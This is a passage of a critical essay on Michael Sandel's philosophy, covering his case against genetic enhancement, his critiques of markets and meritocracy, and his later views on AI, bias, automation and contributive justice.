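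Sandel's idea of giftedness is that our talents are not wholly our own doing, however hard we work at them, and that not everything in the world is open to whatever use we may want to make of it. He illustrated the first point with two baseball players, Pete Rose, who made up for modest talent with effort, and Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look easy. Fans admire both, but if effort mattered most, a mediocre player who trained harder than Michael Jordan would deserve a bigger contract. He illustrated the second point by imagining a gene altered so that hens no longer want to roam. The hens would suffer less in their cages, and no human achievement would be at stake, yet he expected readers to find something troubling in it.

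A person can accept that talents are unearned without accepting that they should be left as they are. Bad eyesight is as unearned as perfect pitch, and people correct it without hesitation. The word "gift" makes the two ideas seem closer than they are, because someone who receives a gift usually owes the giver some respect for it. Meilaender asked Sandel whether there has to be a giver. Sandel answered that the idea is a religious sensibility but may not require religion, and when George pressed him, he said he did not know. A reviewer in Commonweal pointed out that unbelievers happily talk about a musician's gifts. They usually mean only that the musician did not create her talent, which gives them no reason to leave it as it is.

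The council debated the paper on 12 December 2002. In the council's transcript, *What's Wrong with Enhancement* (2002), the columnist Charles Krauthammer says that Sandel's argument seems to undermine the whole of medicine, which exists to overcome nature. He found such radical conservatism "delightful" coming from Sandel. Sandel denied that people should accept nature as it is. He wanted to leave room for "repairing the given world", but he also wanted people to look carefully at what they were about to repair. His example was Ritalin, a stimulant that doctors prescribe to restless children, which the members had discussed that day. The drug might well calm a boy like Huckleberry Finn, but his teachers would then never learn to value the spirit they had seen as a nuisance.

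Meilaender sympathised but wanted a criterion for telling when changing things is creative and when it is destructive. He was glad when his dentist gave him novocaine instead of accepting the given, and he thought parents should civilise their children as well as accept them. Sandel said that the question had no general answer and that people would have to argue about each case. Krauthammer proposed a simpler rule, that mastery is welcome against disease but should stop when it reaches "the land of the normal". The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga asked what the Harvard faculty would say if the university refused every applicant who had taken Ritalin or a test-preparation course. Sandel did not know, and thought it might be wiser to ask his students.

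### Humility, responsibility and solidarity

In the Atlantic essay, Sandel tried to explain in secular terms what people would lose if they stopped seeing talents as gifts. He argued that parents would lose a lesson in humility. Loving children they did not pick teaches them what William May, a theologian on the council, called an "openness to the unbidden". Parents who select their children's traits would get less practice in living with what they did not choose.

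Sandel argued that genetic enhancement would increase people's responsibility until it became a burden. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel reported that players on some teams already criticised teammates who took the field without stimulants for "playing naked". Parents would likewise have to answer for failing to choose certain traits for their children.

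The third loss, solidarity, matters most to Sandel's politics. Healthy people pay for the sick through insurance because nobody knows who will fall ill. If genetic tests could predict this, people with good genes would leave and the scheme would collapse. Sandel thinks something similar holds for society. Successful people have a reason to share with others as long as they see their talents as luck, an idea that became central to his later criticism of merit. If they came to see their talents as achievements, they would think they deserved everything they earned.

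Kurtulmuş objects that luck would still matter even with perfect control over genes, because two people with the same genes can grow up in different circumstances and fare differently. Sandel's reply to the autonomy argument, that no child chooses her genes, creates another difficulty. If he is right, a girl whose parents bought her a talent for mathematics has done no more to deserve it than a girl born with one, and she has the same reason to share what she earns from it. Sandel can still say that she would be less likely to feel this, since her family would think of the talent as something they had paid for, but he admits that this psychological prediction is speculative.

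The argument is also hard to reconcile with his first book, which denied that undeserved talents alone give other people a claim on the earnings from them. In 2004 he wrote that talents are good fortune and that "we therefore have an obligation to share this bounty". He may intend the idea of a gift to explain this obligation, since he speaks of talents "for which we are indebted". But a debt must be owed to someone. A believer can say that she owes it to God, who wants her to share. Sandel's secular version needs the existing community that his first book called for, and calling talents gifts does not show that there is one.

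### Choosing a daughter

Sex selection is a good test of the argument because Sandel describes a case that avoids nearly all the usual objections. A clinic in Virginia sorted sperm before conception, which is possible because sperm that produce girls carry more DNA. It accepted only couples who wanted a child of the sex they had fewer of, and most of its clients chose girls. A couple with two sons who used this method to have a daughter would destroy no embryos and would not add to any shortage of girls, and their daughter could not have chosen her own sex anyway. Sandel's remaining objection is to "the hubris of the designing parents", who want to master the mystery of birth.

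That seems a harsh description of this couple. They control one fact about the child, who may still turn out shy, stubborn or tone-deaf, and they would presumably love a third son if the sorting failed. Another couple might use the same clinic because any son of theirs could inherit haemophilia. Sandel says that preventing illness honours nature, so he would probably approve. Yet both couples exercise the same control, so the difference must lie in their reasons, and wanting a daughter is not an obviously bad one. The charge of hubris becomes more convincing as parents choose more traits, but Sandel has no rule for deciding when they have chosen too many.

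Defenders of enhancement also ask how choosing genes differs from paying for tutors, tennis camps and piano lessons. Sandel replies that it differs less than people think, but he objects to both because he sees parents who frantically manage their children's lives as exerting the same excessive control. This position is consistent, but it makes his argument more about ambitious parenting than about genetics.

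Sandel also does not think that free choice removes the problem. In 1980 the philanthropist Robert Graham opened a sperm bank to breed clever children from Nobel laureates. Few laureates volunteered, and it closed in 1999. California Cryobank, a commercial firm, had no such mission, but it recruited donors near Harvard and Stanford and accepted fewer than 5% of applicants. Its ideal donor was six feet tall with a college degree, because customers wanted that. Sandel argued that anyone who dislikes the first bank should dislike the second, since both turn children into products of design.

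Several liberal philosophers disagreed. They thought the old eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, was wrong because it was coercive and unfair. Nicholas Agar proposed a "liberal eugenics" in which the state stays neutral about what sort of children parents should have. Sandel had been attacking that kind of neutrality for twenty years, and he pointed out that Rawls himself had briefly endorsed measures to preserve the general level of natural abilities. But the sperm banks do not quite prove Sandel's point. Graham wanted to counteract the breeding of "retrograde humans", whereas a customer who wants a tall donor may just be vain. One can object to Graham's contempt for other people without objecting to every choice of donor.

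### Kamm's objection and Sandel's reply

Frances Kamm (2006), in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement*, asked whether a desire for mastery lies behind enhancement, and whether it would make enhancement wrong if it did. As Kurtulmuş sets out her argument, people may want mastery only as a means to something good, such as a healthier or happier child, in which case they clearly value something outside their own will. They may also want it for its own sake but as one aim among others, and still welcome good things that come unplanned. Finally, Kamm imagines a scientist who is looking for a cure for congenital blindness and cares only about mastering nature. He is not admirable, but it is surely permissible for him to find the cure.

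Sandel answered her in the 2007 book, also called *The Case Against Perfection*, which expands the essay and adds an epilogue on embryos. He wrote that he had never claimed that people who use enhancement necessarily desire mastery, or that such a desire is a sin no good result could outweigh. He was concerned with enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being". He saw a danger to practices that depend on accepting what is given, such as parental love and the admiration of natural talent, and to freedom. He called changing our nature to fit the world "the deepest form of disempowerment", because it distracts people from changing the world.

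This concedes a lot, because if the problem is a habit that spreads through a society, Sandel has not shown that any particular couple does wrong, and Kamm's scientist can carry on. Kurtulmuş adds that damage to parental love is a cost like any other, which people can weigh against the benefits as long as they do not define costs too narrowly. Sandel had said that weighing costs and benefits misses the point. A Times Literary Supplement reviewer, quoted on Sandel's page for *The Case Against Perfection*, called the book "more a lyrical plea for reverence and humility" than a watertight case.

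The argument about freedom is better, at least against some enhancements. A healthy student who takes Ritalin to get through an exam is adapting himself to a competition that he and others might have tried to change. Parents who buy growth hormone because short men are treated badly are doing the same for their son. The argument resembles the case for civic freedom in *Democracy's Discontent*, but it hardly applies to the couple who want a daughter, since they are not giving in to anyone's demands.

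Kurtulmuş thinks Sandel misdescribes the danger and that it concerns identity more than freedom. A person who would change any trait whenever it was to her advantage would have no trait she was committed to keeping, and he doubts she would still be a person in the full sense. She would closely resemble the unencumbered self that Sandel had criticised in Rawls.

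## Markets, merit and artificial intelligence, 2009–2026

Sandel gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks, in June 2009, nine months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The first of the four, "Markets and Morals", was about how far buying and selling should extend into the rest of life. Another covered his case against genetic enhancement. He had worried about the trade in eggs and sperm when he was on the bioethics council, and he now had similar worries about markets in schools, hospitals and armies.

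### What a price can do

Sandel developed the theme of that lecture in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). In the book he distinguishes a market economy, which he calls a valuable tool for organising production, from a market society, in which nearly everything is for sale. He thinks the United States drifted into being a market society over about thirty years without ever debating the change. *Markets & Morals*, a Harvard University web page of his talks and writings on the subject, mentions payments to children for reading books, to doctors for diagnosing dementia and to volunteers for testing risky drugs.

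Sandel's first objection is that markets can be unfair. A woman who sells a kidney to pay her rent may not be choosing freely, and the more things money can buy, the harder it is to be poor. Inequality would matter much less if money bought only yachts and holidays, and not good schools and political influence. This objection concerns the circumstances of the sale, so it would no longer apply if buyers and sellers were equally well off.

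His other objection, which he calls corruption, would remain. He thinks putting a price on some goods changes them for the worse. A child who earns two dollars for every book she finishes may read more, but she may also learn to think of reading as a chore. In one of his examples, day-care centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, because they treated the fine as a fee and stopped feeling guilty. In another, 51% of the residents of a Swiss village told researchers they would accept a nuclear waste site, but only 25% said they would once the researchers added an offer of yearly payments.

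These findings show that money can drive out a sense of duty. Anyone who designs incentives has to account for that, and an economist can do so by setting a bigger fine or by not using money as an incentive. Sandel's claim that markets corrupt goods is stronger, because calling reading or citizenship degraded requires a view of what it is for. Sandel accepts this and wants citizens to argue about each good in turn, much as he had his students argue about golf. Someone waiting for a kidney might answer that the supply matters more to her than the meaning of the gift, and the book has no formula for weighing the two.

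The book and the lectures made him a regular critic of economists in their own field. In 2018 he received Spain's Princess of Asturias Award for Social Sciences, according to Harvard University's biography of him.

### Winners who think they earned it

The British sociologist Michael Young coined the word "meritocracy" in the late 1950s as a warning. In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), Sandel argues that Young was right. Sandel attacks the belief that people who win a fair competition deserve everything that comes with winning. He does not object to giving jobs to people who can do them, and he wants a well-qualified surgeon if he needs surgery.

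Sandel expects meritocracy to produce arrogance at the top and humiliation at the bottom even if everyone starts level, whereas most of its critics complain that the competition is rigged. In a fair competition, the winners would have better grounds for thinking that their success was their own doing, and the losers could no longer blame the system. Unlike a farmhand in an aristocracy, who knew that his birth had decided his position, a man who fails in a perfect meritocracy has to conclude that he wasn't good enough.

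He also thinks the winners would still be wrong to believe they deserve their rewards. Their talents are partly luck, as he had argued with his example of first-born children and his idea of giftedness, and they are also lucky to live in a society that prizes those talents. He made this argument to the economist Daron Acemoglu in *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market* (Sandel and Acemoglu, 2026), a conversation published by Project Syndicate. The basketball players LeBron James and Stephen Curry would have been just as gifted in Renaissance Italy, but Italians then cared more about fresco painting. Sandel doubts that either man deserves to earn 2,000 times as much as a schoolteacher.

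The book also tries to explain populism. Sandel told Harvard Magazine that people should not separate economic grievances too sharply from cultural ones. In his account, globalisation widened the gap between rich and poor, and graduates who had done well out of it looked down on people without degrees, who then turned to politicians promising retribution. This history is much harder to accept than the claim that luck shapes success. Factory closures and the arrival of social media in the same decades may also have contributed to the anger, and the book relies heavily on how politicians talked, which cannot show how much of that anger came from feeling despised.

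Sandel says these voters lacked contributive justice, meaning a fair chance to contribute to the common good and be recognised for it, whereas distributive justice concerns who gets which income and wealth. A warehouse worker may complain that his wages are too low and that nobody thinks his work matters, but a government cheque addresses only his wages. Sandel thinks the pandemic briefly made people notice how much they depended on warehouse workers, grocery clerks and nursing assistants, but then everyone "went back to business as usual".

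The idea requires a way of judging contributions other than by what they earn, and Sandel argues that people already have one. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher who washes cars after school to make ends meet starts cooking methamphetamine and earns millions, but viewers do not think he has become more useful. The example shows that pay does not always reflect contribution, but it is an easy case because the drug kills people. It gives little help in comparing the contributions of a nurse and a lawyer.

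Two later books connect this with Sandel's older concerns. For the 2022 edition of *Democracy's Discontent*, he dropped the chapters on constitutional law and added an account of what had gone wrong since the 1990s. He argues that both American parties embraced a globalisation led by finance and presented it as a force of nature that citizens could not vote on. As a result, he says, citizens lost some of their civic freedom along with their jobs. *Equality* (2025) is a conversation with Thomas Piketty, a French economist who studies the history of wealth. It treats inequalities of money, political power and dignity as separate problems. Piketty trusts steep taxes and larger public services to remedy much of the inequality, while Sandel emphasises dignity, which he thinks these measures would not fully restore.

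### Swimming pools and stock buybacks

Sandel's remedies are weaker than his diagnosis. In *The Tyranny of Merit* he proposes that the most selective universities reject applicants who could not do the work and choose among the rest by lottery. This might teach the students who get in some humility, but most American adults have no bachelor's degree and would notice no difference. He also told Harvard Magazine that universities should stop acting as "sorting machines", that broadcasters should stage longer arguments between people who disagree, and that governments should try new forms of citizen participation alongside elected assemblies. He wants more parks, municipal swimming pools and stadiums where people of different classes meet. These suggestions are sensible, but shared public places seem unlikely to change how people in high-paid jobs regard those in low-paid ones.

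Acemoglu said that esteem develops by itself, and asked how anyone could deliberately reshape it when the market so strongly influences what people admire. Sandel answered that a market consists of rules, and a country can change the rules and still have a market. It could restrict share buybacks, tax speculation, or stop taxing wages at higher rates than capital gains. He cited an estimate by Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator after the 2008 crash, that 85% of bank credit in countries such as the United States and Britain funds speculation.

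Acemoglu was less sure that anyone could draw the line between useful and wasteful finance. Spending billions on computers that beat the market by a millisecond is plainly wasteful, but before 2008 many people thought mortgage-backed securities, which bundle home loans for sale to investors, were useful because they spread risk and directed money to house buyers. Sandel teased him for being a moderate.

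Earlier in the same conversation, Acemoglu remarked that even a 50% tax on the earnings of technology billionaires would leave their sense of superiority intact, and Sandel replied, "Exactly." If so, taxes alone cannot deliver contributive justice, since a trader who pays a high tax can still tell himself that he earned the money. Banning his trade might do more, because the country would be deciding that it was not a contribution. Sandel seems to have this in mind when he says that with fewer outsize rewards the successful "might not appear so Olympian", though he does not say so explicitly.

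### From stem cells to algorithms

Sandel came to artificial intelligence through biology. He and the stem cell scientist Douglas Melton had taught "Ethics and Biotechnology" on and off for about ten years, gradually adding robots, algorithms and big data. By October 2015 he was treating the two subjects together, asking at a public debate at Faneuil Hall in Boston what place accident and imperfection would have in an era of smart machines and genetic engineering (Pazzanese 2015). He had earlier asked nearly the same question about designer babies.

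The revised course began in autumn 2019 as "Tech Ethics: AI, Biotech, and the Future of Human Nature". According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard College Debuts Gen Ed* (2019), its questions included whether algorithms could decide cases better than juries and whether parents should be able to choose a child's sex or intelligence. Sandel and Melton opened it to law, business and medical students as well as undergraduates, and held it at the Business School, across the river from the College. Sandel wasn't sure that undergraduates would make the trip, but more than 1,000 students came on the first day. He told Takahashi, for the Business School student newspaper article *A Brave New World*, that earlier classes had found designer babies fascinating but remote, whereas these students used technology companies' products every hour.

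In Harvard Gazette's *Great promise but potential for peril* (2020), Sandel named privacy, bias and the role of human judgement as three worries about AI. On bias he disagreed with Joseph Fuller, who teaches management at Harvard Business School. Fuller thought the panic was overblown because hiring has always been full of prejudice, and careful use of software lets an employer consider more applicants with less favouritism. Sandel replied that AI copies human biases and also gives them "a kind of scientific credibility".

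Fuller and Sandel could both be right. Fuller is comparing the software with the recruiters it replaces, and an employer can run the same CV through a program under a thousand different names, which would be hard with a recruiter. Sandel worries that an applicant who might have challenged a prejudiced manager will not challenge a score. That is a reason to require such tests and publish the results. Sandel called for more regulation and more self-regulation, and said that business leaders "can't have it both ways" by refusing both responsibility and oversight.

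He considered the third worry the hardest, and asked whether machines could outthink people or whether some human judgement was indispensable. In an episode of BBC Radio 4's *The Public Philosopher*, he asked students at the London School of Economics whether they would rather have an algorithm or a person mark their exams, and how much of their faith in technology came from mistrust of human subjectivity.

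### An actor, a mother and a dating app

In January 2024 Sandel led sessions on "Ethics in the Age of AI" at the World Economic Forum in Davos and then at Harvard. He went quickly through what he called the familiar worries about jobs, bias, privacy and democracy, and said he wanted to discuss whether technology will change what it means to be human. He did not list the possibility that a powerful system might escape human control, a fear many AI researchers had voiced publicly by then.

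The Harvard Gazette's *Will tech change what it means to be human?* (2024) describes the evening at Harvard when Sandel showed a clip of Harrison Ford, made forty years younger by software for an Indiana Jones film, and asked whether it bothered anyone. One student said it treated ageing as something wrong. Sandel asked him whether it would be all right to make a young actor look old. In another clip, the actor Michael B. Jordan objected to the idea of bringing back Sidney Poitier, who had died in 2022, because Poitier had not chosen it. When Sandel asked him to suppose that Poitier had consented, Jordan was still troubled and, after some thought, said that a feeling of authenticity would be missing.

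Sandel had used this method in writing about enhancement, and it has the same weakness here. Jordan's unease remains even when the question of consent is set aside, but "authenticity" mostly describes that unease without explaining it, and audiences have long accepted make-up, stunt doubles and dubbed voices. The threat to an actor's livelihood would be a clearer reason to object, and it is part of the familiar worry about jobs.

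Sandel ended by asking the students whether they would trust a dating app or their mother more to find them a life partner. One chose his mother and said that trusting the app meant believing that love is rational. Another wondered about an app with data on millions of happy couples. Digital Watch's *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2024), an automated summary of the recording, reports that audience members at Davos argued that people change after any test, and that the clammy hands and false starts of courtship teach them how to love.

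Objections about what an app cannot take into account are likely to weaken as the apps improve. The point about clammy hands is stronger because it would hold even if the app were always right. It resembles the "openness to the unbidden" that Sandel wanted parents to keep. But it is also an objection to letting a mother choose, since her son would skip the false starts too.

The Davos session also covered avatars of the dead, which companies hope to build from a person's messages and posts so that relatives could keep talking to them. According to Digital Watch's summary, Sandel worries that people may confuse virtual community and connection with real community and connection. He could give a stronger reason for this worry than authenticity. He values swimming pools and stadiums because people there meet others they did not choose and have to put up with them, which they don't have to do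 with a chatbot that adapts to its user. But the chatbot may still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have no company.

Sandel has taken these cases to wider audiences. He discussed them, along with the use of dead musicians' voices, at the Hay Festival in Wales for BBC Radio 4's *The Ethics of AI* (2024). In Harvard Online's two-and-a-half-hour course *Tech Ethics*, he talks with Jordan and a panel from the technology industry.

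### Who decides what technology is for

By 2025 Sandel was paying more attention to work. In June he appeared on the podcast of Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who campaigns against technology that exploits its users' attention. The Center for Humane Technology's *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025) summarises the conversation. Technology executives promise that AI will bring cheap goods, a high income for everyone and freedom from drudgery. Sandel recalled that the advocates of globalisation had also promised shared prosperity, and that industrial towns had borne the losses. He added that even if the promise came true this time, people with plenty of money but no way to contribute would still lack what he calls contributive justice.

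That October the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles announced that he had won its $1 million prize for philosophy and culture, which Sandbu calls "a sort of Nobel for public philosophers". He accepted it in April 2026. The conversation with Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, came out the month before and contains Sandel's fullest argument about AI.

Defenders of globalisation used to say that trade policy was a political choice but technology was inevitable. Acemoglu's research persuaded Sandel that people choose the direction of technology too. Venture capitalists in Silicon Valley now make most of that choice, and they favour machines that replace workers, though engineers could instead build tools that make workers more productive. Since work brings recognition as well as pay, the choice affects how citizens regard one another, and Sandel concludes that they should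 debate what technology is for instead of leaving it to investors.

Acemoglu added that neither a universal basic income nor shares in technology companies would necessarily restore contributive justice or revive civic life. He also saw a danger that AI companies will come to control the public sphere where any such debate has to take place.

The claim that technology has no fixed direction seems right, and Sandel needs it, because if the direction were fixed there would be nothing to debate. But the choice between replacing workers and helping them is less clear than he suggests. A program that lets one paralegal do the work of three makes her more productive and can put two others out of a job. Whether it counts as replacing workers depends on how much more legal work people want at the lower price, which engineers can't settle in advance.

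The step from work to recognition also has a gap. Sandel denies that pay measures contribution, and if he is right, a woman who loses her job to a machine can still contribute by looking after her father or coaching a team. He could reply that she would feel the loss anyway, because most people today treat a paid job as proof that someone contributes. That is probably true, but it is at least as much a reason to change what people honour as to steer AI away from automation.

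Acemoglu agreed with most of this but feared that if the market stopped setting the worth of work, intellectual elites would set it. Governments subsidise opera, whose audience is largely rich and educated, but not heavy metal, which came out of working-class pubs. Sandel answered that citizens should judge what work is worth. But a majority can also be snobbish or intolerant, and Acemoglu wanted a firm core of individual freedoms to protect people from their own communities. Sandel called such rights indispensable but would not base them on neutrality. He defends free speech, for example, because people cannot govern themselves without the freedom to criticise their government. That justification covers political dissent well, but it is less obvious how it would protect a young atheist who wants only to leave a religious community quietly.

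Acemoglu also said that AI was already moving towards automation, and questioned whether deliberation could work before the damage became irreversible. Sandel said that this was the biggest question for him too, and that "the hour is late". He takes hope from what he sees as a hunger for better public argument, and the crowds at his lectures are some evidence of it. But the forums he wants would need power over the companies that build AI, and he did not say how they would get it.
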